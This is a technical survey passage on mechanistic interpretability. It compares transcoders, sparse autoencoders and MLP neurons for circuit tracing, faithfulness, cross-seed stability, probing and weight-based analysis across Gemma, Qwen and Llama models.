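To test the circuits, Hanna and Ameisen changed these planning features inside the original models. They multiplied the change in each feature's activation by the feature's decoder vector and added the result to the real MLP output. Unlike replacing the whole layer, as in the greater-than comparison, this doesn't introduce the transcoder's error. Setting the features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed, but doing the same to random features did not help. Neither change had much effect on "a", which is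 more common and apparently needs no planning.

They also repeated the changes with all other features held fixed, leaving only the direct effect on the logits, which was much weaker. Direct logit attribution alone would therefore have missed an important part of this circuit, the route through features for "a" and "an".

When completing rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models had features for the required sound at the end of the first line. Suppressing these features and strengthening those from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme to the new sound in about 40 per cent of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so there was little sign that the models had planned the line around it.

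Two of the early findings carried over well to these models. Features for recognisable words and sounds feed later features that make particular outputs more likely, and attention heads carry features between positions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to Gemma 3 4B, which also accepts images, although human experts still have to turn each graph into a circuit. Interpreting a feature from its weights alone has carried over less well. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that in some GPT-2 cases this interpretation agreed with the texts that activate the feature, but that later work on a newer model found that interference was a major limitation.

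*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) also found features for years. It studied questions whose answer depends on the date, such as who won Germany's Basketball Bundesliga in 2022 or 2024. In Gemma 2 2B, transcoders for layers 4 to 7 had both general features for time and features for particular years. A circuit made from SAE features for the same question had few nodes in those layers, but this comparison covers only one question. The paper prefers transcoders on the grounds that they leave fewer error nodes, and cites Dunefsky and colleagues for this, but they found transcoders and SAEs about equally unfaithful to the model and left a comparison of their errors to later work.

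## Testing whether the features match the layer's own units

The circuits in the previous section are made of transcoder features, so they explain how a model works only if those features correspond to something the MLP layer itself computes with. A transcoder can predict the layer's output well even without this correspondence. Two studies from October 2026 tested for it. One trained a small language model whose units are known, and the other examined published transcoders for ordinary models.

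### Why low error doesn't settle the question

A transcoder's loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, and many different sets of features can provide both. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple case where training produces the wrong set. The original layer returns the absolute value of each input number, using two neurons per number, ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$). On random inputs, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then put one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and produces the whole output at once.

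The sparsity penalty explains the extra feature, because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three. But the original layer has no unit for the repeated input. Suppose the extra feature computes ReLU($x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$) and writes the result to all three positions. For the input (1, 1, 1), it returns (1, 1, 1), as the original layer does. For (1, 1, 0.5), the original layer returns (1, 1, 0.5), while this feature on its own returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

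Web text contains a lot of repeated boilerplate, and a language model may have memorised some of it. A transcoder feature for that memorised text would be correct. But the transcoder's error can be just as low when only the transcoder has memorised the text.

Olah points out that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's computation, since it has to match the model again after a single nonlinearity. Cross-layer transcoders can diverge further. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found that, in a toy model of Boolean logic, they can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same behaviour. A per-layer transcoder can't skip layers like this, because its features write only to their own layer's output.

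### A language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model whose MLP layers are sparse from the start. It has five layers and vectors of 256 numbers, and its training data was TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x))$$

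with $K = 8$. The output on any token is therefore a sum of eight vectors that the researchers can look up, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

The sparse model's neurons are also much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. In a detection test, descriptions of 100 random neurons scored 87 per cent on average, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model with the same loss and 67 per cent for one with the same number of neurons. One neuron in the sparse model responds to verbs such as "plan" and "discuss", another to mentions of loud noises.

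Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an MLP-out SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active per token. To compare the learned vectors $r_j$ with the layer's true vectors $u_i$, they found the closest learned vector to each true one and averaged the similarities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

The transcoder had a normalised error (a measure similar to FVU) of 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. The transcoder's decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true output vectors, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. Its encoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.564 to the neurons' input vectors.

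The transcoder clearly did better, but its mean cosine similarity of 0.709 is far from full recovery. That corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and 8,192 random vectors in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The average could mean that the transcoder found nearly every neuron approximately, or that it found about 60 per cent of them exactly and the rest no better than chance. Rare neurons probably account for part of the shortfall, because they count as much as common ones in the similarity score but hardly affect the error. About 3.5 per cent of the neurons almost never activate, so a transcoder has almost no data to learn them from.

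The score also matches input and output vectors separately. A neuron's closest encoder vector may belong to one transcoder feature and its closest decoder vector to another, so a good score on both doesn't guarantee that any single feature matches both of the neuron's vectors.

### Does the transcoder win because the model is built like one?

The sparse layer has the same form as a TopK transcoder with eight active features, so it would not be surprising if a transcoder copied it well. That result might be little evidence about ordinary MLP layers.

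Korznikov and colleagues give two replies. First, the layer suits the SAE just as well. The SAE's input is the layer's output, which is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, and this matches the assumption behind SAEs. Second, they trained both methods with sparsity settings that don't match the layer. They varied the number of active features and tried BatchTopK and a Matryoshka version, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to work on their own. The table gives averages over three seeds, so its first row differs slightly from the figures above.

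| Sparsity setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Output similarity, transcoder | Output similarity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

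The transcoder does better in every row, so an exact match of form can't fully explain its advantage. But this answers only part of the objection, because all five transcoders still have the right number of features and imitate a layer that is in fact sparse. The layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B aren't sparse, and on those models plain transcoders raised the loss more than MLP-out SAEs did. So the low error on TinyStories doesn't carry over to ordinary models, and the advantage in finding the right vectors may not either.

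An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows how hard it is to recover the neurons of an ordinary layer. They trained a copy of one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, with the same gated design and number of neurons (10,240), to reproduce the original's outputs. The copy left only 2.3 per cent of the variance unexplained, but it matched just 73 per cent of the original neurons at a cosine similarity of 0.7. A copy with an eighth as many neurons left 15 per cent unexplained and matched fewer than one neuron in a hundred. Their transcoders for another layer of the same model had errors similar to that 15 per cent.

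It is also unclear what a transcoder should recover from an ordinary layer. Korznikov and colleagues compressed their sparse layer of 8,192 neurons into an ordinary layer of 1,024, and each compressed neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 of the sparse ones. The four that contributed most to one compressed neuron had nothing obvious in common. If ordinary MLP layers are compressed in a similar way, their real units are concepts spread across neurons, and a transcoder should separate those concepts instead of copying the neurons. Training a transcoder on the compressed layer and comparing its features with the original sparse neurons would directly test whether it does.

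### Neuron features in published transcoders

Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary model, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the neurons, which are known to exist. They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

All of these models have gated MLP layers, where a neuron's activation depends on two vectors of input weights, $g$ and $u$. When $g \cdot x$ is large, the activation is close to $(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$, and its gradient with respect to the input is

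$$(u \cdot x)\,g + (g \cdot x)\,u$$

If $g \cdot x$ and $u \cdot x$ are both about 3, the gradient points along $u + g$. If $u \cdot x$ is about −3 instead, the gradient points along $u - g$. A strongly active neuron therefore responds to one of two directions, with a positive activation for one and a negative activation for the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. The 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 sign-split neurons, each with one input direction and one output direction.

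A transcoder feature is a **neuron feature** if its encoder vector matches a neuron's input direction and its decoder vector matches the same neuron's output direction, both with a cosine similarity above a threshold. The threshold is 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others. Both are far above chance, since a random vector in Gemma 3 4B would have a similarity of about 0.08 to the closest of 20,480 random directions.

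Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but account for much of the activity. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9 per cent of the features in one transcoder passed the 0.6 threshold, and they produced 64 per cent of all activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, neuron features produced 83 per cent of activations. On average, neuron features activate more than ten times as often as other features.

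Whether they make up over half of late-layer activations, as claimed, depends on the threshold and the transcoder. They do in 7 of the 13 transcoders at the stricter threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model. The table shows some of the range.

| Transcoder | Share of active features, first half of layers | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, lower L0 | 22% | 53% |
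| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

In Gemma 3 4B, the share rises from almost zero in the earliest layers to more than half by the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. Qwen-3 1.7B shows the opposite trend.

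Neuron features are also common in circuits. In attribution graphs for up to 200 prompts per transcoder, they made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders, and at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers. Keeping only the most influential nodes left their share in the later layers about the same and usually reduced their share in the early layers.

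A feature and a neuron with matching weights could still be active on different tokens, so Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a neuron's activation predicts whether the matching feature is active. The score is 1 for perfect prediction and 0.5 for guessing. Among 238 pairs with closely matching output vectors, the median score was 0.977, but 29 per cent of pairs scored below 0.7. The poor scores came mostly from features whose encoder vectors matched badly, so it is sensible to require both vectors to match. A similarity threshold of 0.7 looks safer than 0.6, because in most of the few pairs with an encoder similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, the neuron's activation predicted the feature's activity poorly.

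### Agreement between training runs

If a feature reflects something in the layer, a second training run with a different random seed should find it again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. TopK SAEs agreed less across seeds than ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

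Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same test on TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run.

| Transcoder width | Shared features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
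| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. At a width of one million, about 2 per cent of features were shared, and they produced 14 per cent of the activations. These 22,000 shared features are not just the layer's neurons, although the layer has a similar number of sign-split neurons (20,480). Fewer than half of them are neuron features, but over 90 per cent of the neuron features at that width were shared.

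JumpReLU gave a very different result. Two JumpReLU transcoders with a width of 262,000 shared about 67,000 features, but each had only about 13,000 neuron features. More than 50,000 features therefore recurred without matching any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't explain these features. The result doesn't fit their broader claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer, and it matters because many of the transcoders people download use JumpReLU.

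A feature that doesn't recur across training runs may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, differing only in their random seeds. Features that almost never recurred had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, and many responded to fragments of words. But although the individual decoder vectors of these features differed between runs, together they occupied similar subspaces in every run.

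Gerasimov and colleagues studied only SAEs, so whether transcoders behave the same way remains to be tested. If they do, some unstable transcoder features are arbitrary pieces of real structure, and researchers will have to interpret them as a group.

### Comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes

The repeated-input example suggests another test, which is to compare how the outputs change when the input changes. At (1, 1, 1), the original layer and the memorising feature return the same output, but each output number from the layer depends only on the input number in the same position, while each one from the feature depends on all three inputs.

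A Jacobian records these dependencies. It is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output $i$ per unit of change in input $j$. For a transcoder without a skip connection, it has a simple form. With $e_k$ and $d_k$ for the encoder and decoder vectors of feature $k$, it is a sum over the features active on the token:

$$J_{TC} = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} d_k\, e_k^T$$

**Jacobian alignment** is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the original layer's Jacobian, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. In the example, restricted to the first three positions, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's consists entirely of ones. The alignment is

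$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3}\times 3} \approx 0.58$$

even though the outputs are identical.

For a JumpReLU transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found an alignment of about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same value, and the other features alone gave about 0.05. The pattern was similar in late layers of the other five Gemma 3 transcoders they tested. In those layers, an equal number of the MLP's most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

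An alignment of 0.3 is better than it sounds, because a sum of a few dozen terms can't reproduce the full matrix. Olah also argues that a perfect match would be undesirable. If a layer represents a concept with ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian contains traces of those other concepts, which a good transcoder should leave out.

The measure shouldn't be biased towards neurons just because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. If ten neurons together represent a concept, their terms should add up to one large component in the direction of that concept, and a transcoder feature for the concept would match that component. The low score of the other features is therefore evidence against them as a group, although some may still be accurate.

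A Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes around one input, whereas researchers who test circuits often switch features off completely. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that their general tests of faithfulness are limited to these first-order effects. They did remove features in one case study, on the layer of Llama 3.1 8B where earlier work had found 28 neurons that carry out addition. In a transcoder for that layer, they identified 87 related features, of which 63 had output vectors that closely matched one of the neurons and 24 matched less well.

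Removing all 87 features lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Removing only the 63 close matches lowered it to 75.2 per cent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore consider the 24 artefacts of incomplete training. This is doubtful, because removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The weaker matches may be backups that matter only when the main features are missing.

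### Features that stay close to their random start

TopK runs disagree partly because many features stay close to their starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the starting values of two TopK transcoders with 262,000 features to their values after 15,000 training steps. The encoder vectors of neuron features had a median similarity of about zero to their starting directions. For the other features the median was 0.48, and many were above 0.8. Two unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.02.

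A feature whose encoder vector has barely moved from its random initialization mostly reflects the random seed. Its decoder vector may still have learned a useful output for the inputs that activate the feature, which lowers the error without identifying one of the layer's own units.

This finding also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. In a JumpReLU run, the encoder vectors started at the same length as in the TopK runs, but most features that stayed active turned far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. The TopK runs also used far less data than those of Paulo and colleagues. With longer training, more TopK features might turn from their starting directions, and more might then recur between runs.

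Shabalin and Piotrowski next tried **neuron initialisation**, in which each encoder vector starts in the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron, plus some noise, and the decoder vectors start at zero. After training, 92 per cent of features had an encoder vector with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, up from 11 per cent before this change. For decoder vectors, the share rose from 12 to 93 per cent.

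The encoder result mainly shows that TopK features keep their initial encoder directions. The decoder result is more informative because the decoder vectors started at zero and had to learn their directions. However, the 0.5 threshold is looser than the definition of a neuron feature. When the encoder and decoder vectors both had to match the same neuron, 69 per cent of the features in a comparable transcoder did not.

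Changing the starting point had little effect on the error. With 32 active features, the unexplained variance was 19.5 per cent from a random start and 20.9 per cent from neuron directions. The model's predictions, however, stayed slightly closer to the original with the neuron start. So in a real language model too, two transcoders with very different encoder vectors can imitate the same layer almost equally well.

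### What the two studies imply together

On TinyStories, a transcoder recovered the layer's units better than an SAE did. In ordinary models, the features with the best evidence are mostly existing neurons. Both results fit the view that a transcoder can recover units that the layer uses sparsely. Neither shows that a transcoder can separate concepts that a dense layer spreads over many neurons, which was the main reason for replacing neurons.

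Transcoder features may sometimes be more specific than the layer's own neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, but each also responds to other things, such as the word "transparent" or words that sound like "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski found two transcoder features there whose strongest activations were all on the token "red". A weighted sum of four neurons approximates each feature's decoder vector, with similarities of 0.85 and 0.78, but neither feature corresponds to a single neuron. They present this as preliminary evidence from a single prompt.

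A transcoder that copies strongly active neurons in late layers has succeeded if those neurons are real units. If they are mixtures, as in the compressed TinyStories layer, the transcoder has failed to separate them.

For now, how far a circuit explanation can rely on a feature depends partly on where the feature came from. A late-layer feature that matches a neuron and recurs in a second run is well supported. An early-layer feature from a single TopK run has much less evidence behind it, so researchers should test it by intervening in the original model before basing an explanation on it.

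The tests on published transcoders cover dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, so they leave out chat models and GPT-2 small, the source of the earliest circuits. Researchers could look for neuron features in the released GPT-2 transcoders by comparing weights, without training anything new.

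## Choosing between a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder and the layer's own neurons

If many late-layer transcoder features copy single neurons, researchers could skip the transcoder and study the neurons directly. Neurons need no further training, and together they reproduce the layer's output exactly. The usual objection is that they are polysemantic. How much polysemanticity matters depends on whether the researcher wants to explain one prompt, describe a layer's output, find a narrow concept, or identify connections that hold for every text.

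### Turning a gated neuron into two features

To compare neurons with transcoder features, Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation $\sigma(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$, $u = (0, 1)$, and the neuron's output vector is $v$. On the input (3, 3), the activation is about 9, so the neuron outputs about $9v$. On (3, −3), the activation is about −9, so the neuron outputs about $-9v$, the same as a feature with decoder vector $-v$ and an activation of about 9.

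| Feature | Direction it reads | Vector it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive activations | $g + u$ | $v$ |
| Negative activations | $g - u$ | $-v$ |

The two reading directions are nearly perpendicular, because $g$ and $u$ are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. Large activations mostly occur when $g \cdot x$ is positive, and these activations are positive about as often as they are negative.

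The researcher then keeps the $k$ strongest activations on each token and sets the others to zero. The result works like a narrow transcoder but requires no training. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend a $k$ of about 64. A fixed activation cutoff would work poorly for some layers because typical activations in Qwen-3 grow about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

### Explaining one prompt

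The strongest case for neurons comes from circuit tracing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, using the same kind of sentences as Marks and colleagues. They computed each neuron's attribution on 300 pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", kept the neurons with the highest attributions, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

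Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. With every component outside the circuit $C$ fixed at its average, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component averaged. If the intact model has a difference of 4, the averaged model 0 and the circuit 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit averaged and everything else intact, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

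Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than SAE features on such tests. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes. The first was to use the MLP layer's hidden activations as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the layer's output vector, but no nonlinearity acts on those numbers one at a time, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with any of them. Circuits built from the hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the outputs.

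The second change was a better attribution method. Integrated gradients, the usual choice, averages gradients over several steps between the two sentences' activations. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs only one gradient and holds attention scores and normalisation fixed. Llama's nonlinearity multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that factor fixed too. With $s$ for the factor, a neuron's activation is $a = s\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives

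$$x \cdot \nabla a = s\,(u \cdot x)(g \cdot x) + s\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = 2a$$

Each pass through a gated layer would therefore double the attribution, so RelP halves the gradient there.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to SAEs on the MLP outputs. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs on two Gemma 2 models.

Arora and colleagues then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On this question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the total score of the most likely next tokens. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name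 the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer. The descriptions are weaker evidence, because Arora and colleagues knew the six groups from earlier work at Anthropic and left 234 neurons unexplained. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, because when they removed connections from a set of 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness.

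The comparison was also with SAEs, so it doesn't show that neurons match transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders directly, using the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that passes through features rather than error nodes. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

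A neuron circuit can have very high faithfulness and still get a poor replacement score. The agreement test measures faithfulness with the neurons outside the circuit held at their average output, so the circuit only has to account for what differs between singular and plural sentences. The replacement score measures how much of the total influence on the output a few units per token can carry.

A good transcoder can give a more compact graph, perhaps because one feature replaces several neurons that work together. But even transcoder graphs leave out much of the model's computation. In another experiment, per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 had median replacement scores ranging from 0.40 to 0.62.

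Neuron circuits can still be useful when nobody has trained a transcoder for the model. The chat version of Gemma 3 27B often writes distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced this behaviour through neurons, and a language model selected 41 whose descriptions suggested a link to emotion. Multiplying those neurons' output weights by −4 reduced the share of conversations rated clearly distressed from 66 to 31 per cent. Scores on two general benchmarks did not change.

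### Replacing the layer on every token

Explaining a model without the original layer is a harder test, because the few active units have to produce the layer's whole output. When Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoders in 2025, neurons were worse at reconstructing the layer's output and preserving the model's predictions. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison only involved removing neurons with low activations, not using neurons in the tracing algorithm itself. This is a fair objection to using the result against neuron circuits, but the result still holds for replacing a layer.

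Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same on Gemma 3 4B. Its pruned neurons had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. They think the normalisation after the MLP layer is the likely cause.

They then trained a matrix $W$ to correct the pruned output:

$$\hat{y} = W \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i v_i = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i\,(W v_i)$$

The second form shows that each neuron still writes one fixed vector, but the vector is now $Wv_i$ instead of the layer's own $v_i$. With this correction, neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence but still had a much higher FVU, and the pattern held across the models tested. With $p_y$ for the original model's next-token probabilities and $q_y$ for those after the replacement, KL divergence is

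$$\text{KL} = \sum_y p_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Like spliced-in loss, KL can rank replacements differently from FVU. Suppose a layer outputs (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. A replacement that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 but loses the only number the later layers use, while one that outputs (7, 1) has a squared error of 9 but leaves the predictions unchanged.

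Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons already capture what matters for the model's predictions, and that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for them. A further correction supports this, since adding a direct path from the layer's input lowered FVU but not KL.

However, the comparison favours neurons in one respect. The researchers trained $W$ partly to reduce KL divergence, but they describe no similar tuning for the transcoders, which are normally trained on reconstruction error alone. $W$ has about 6.6 million weights in Gemma 3 4B, enough to make a considerable difference. A fairer test would give each transcoder the same correction, or the short final phase of KL training that McDougall and colleagues used. Until someone runs that test, we can't say how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the tuning.

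### Describing what a layer writes

An MLP-out SAE is the natural choice for describing a layer's output, because it trains on that vector. SAEs also work on attention outputs and the residual stream, where a transcoder has no MLP layer to imitate. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests whether neurons do as well as SAEs. The paper evaluates them on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs, using either all the neurons or only the ten most active on each token. The table gives results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

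| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Neurons with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Sparse probing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders offer only limited advantages over neurons. The ten strongest neurons do score almost as well as the SAE on interpretability, but they explain only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output, so even good descriptions of them would leave out most of that output. Using all the neurons solves this, but then thousands contribute on each token.

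The neurons' perfect absorption score is weak evidence in their favour, since neurons with random weights score almost as well. If a unit doesn't represent a simple concept, a more specific unit has nothing to absorb from it.

One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The researcher judged 27 of the transcoder's features interpretable, compared with 18 of the neurons from the top-ten version, 15 of the SAE's features and 14 of the ordinary neurons. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word. For concepts that span several words, the four counts ranged only from 8 to 11.

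How neurons compare with transcoder features also depends on how strongly the units are active. In a test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, a language model read ten passages for each of two units and decided which unit another passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores when the passages came from the whole range of activations.

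So a neuron's label may describe its strongest activations well but its ordinary ones badly. Someone studying only a layer's largest contributions can start with neurons, but describing the output more fully requires an SAE or a transcoder. The SAE reconstructs the output slightly better in this table, but Paulo and colleagues found in their 2025 comparison that transcoder features were easier to describe.

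### Finding a narrow concept

In sparse probing, a researcher takes texts labelled by whether they contain a concept, picks the units whose average activation differs most between the two groups, and trains a simple classifier on those units' activations. The usual score is AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

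Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 113 such tasks, on topics including sentiment, programming languages and toxicity, with one unit per task. Neurons matched or beat transcoders on all eight models. The gap in average AUC was smallest on Llama 3.1 8B (0.856 for neurons, 0.845 for transcoders) and largest on Gemma 2 2B (0.851 for neurons, 0.780 for transcoders). The gaps narrowed when the classifiers could use more units.

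On Gemma 2 2B, Ye and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. Their figures are for the middle layer and a different transcoder, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski used the best layer for each task. Pruning may also matter. In Ye and colleagues' test, keeping only ten neurons lowered the probing score from 0.83 to 0.77. Shabalin and Piotrowski give conflicting accounts of whether they pruned the neurons in their own test. The result is good evidence that a layer's neurons contain the information, but weaker evidence that pruned neurons do.

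A high probing score doesn't prove that a unit represents the concept. Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

Word pairs show the problem most clearly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". Half of the examples for each pair contained both words and the rest contained only one, so a unit that responded to just one word would score poorly. In layer 0 of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891, and the best transcoder feature had 0.988. With eight units, the scores were 0.991 for neurons and 0.996 for transcoder features, which makes the two look almost equally good.

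For each word pair, the researchers then took the best single unit from the first six layers and looked at the passage that activated it most. That passage contained the pair for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons could separate the examples in the test, but each responded more strongly to something else, so a person searching the neurons for "social security" would probably not find it.

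The size of this advantage depends heavily on the transcoder. On Qwen-3 4B, a Matryoshka TopK transcoder matched 21.7 per cent of the pairs, an ordinary TopK transcoder matched 2.6 per cent, and the neurons matched 0.6 per cent. The two transcoders nevertheless had similar AUCs.

The two "red" features in Gemma 3 4B suggest how a transcoder can separate meanings that neurons mix. Of the three neurons active on the Russian word, the strongest responds to colour words in general, the second to "red" and "transparent", and the third to words that sound like "red".

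One feature's decoder vector is roughly 0.68 times the second neuron's output vector plus 0.38 times the first's, with small contributions from two other neurons. This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the second neuron alone. The second neuron's strongest activations fall into separate groups by meaning, and the feature activates on one of them.

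A second transcoder, from Gemma Scope 2, did not do this on the same prompt. Its graph contained only features that resembled the three neurons, and the one resembling the second neuron responded to both "red" and "transparent".

Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses the word-pair and "red" features. A researcher could test a word-pair feature by suppressing it and checking whether the model's predictions change more after that pair than after either word alone. The answer matters for explaining the model's computation, but it may not matter for searching and labelling text, where a feature only has to respond to the right passages.

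### Reading general connections from weights

The transcoder's clearest advantage is its input-invariant weights, because gated neurons have no exact equivalent. Suppose an earlier neuron writes $v$ and a later one reads with $g'$ and $u'$. When the later neuron is strongly active, each unit of the earlier activation changes it by about

$$(u' \cdot x)(g' \cdot v) + (g' \cdot x)(u' \cdot v)$$

Both terms depend on the input $x$. If $g' \cdot v = 1$ and $u' \cdot v = -1$, the effect is zero when $g' \cdot x$ and $u' \cdot x$ are both 3, but 4 when they are 1 and 5 respectively. Replacing the later neuron's two input vectors with the single direction $g' + u'$ would give a fixed weight of zero, which is correct only in the first case.

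This formula covers only the direct connection between two neurons. Between transcoder features, the corresponding weight is constant whenever the later feature is active, apart from normalisation. A neuron's direct effect on the next-token scores is equally simple, because its output vector is fixed and the model's final step has no gated layer. Output weights can therefore help show which words a neuron promotes, but explaining in general how neurons activate one another requires example texts.

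### When the model already has many neurons

The choice may be different for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs. These models have far more neurons per layer than dense models that use similar compute per token. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two features per neuron, one for each sign of the neuron's activation.

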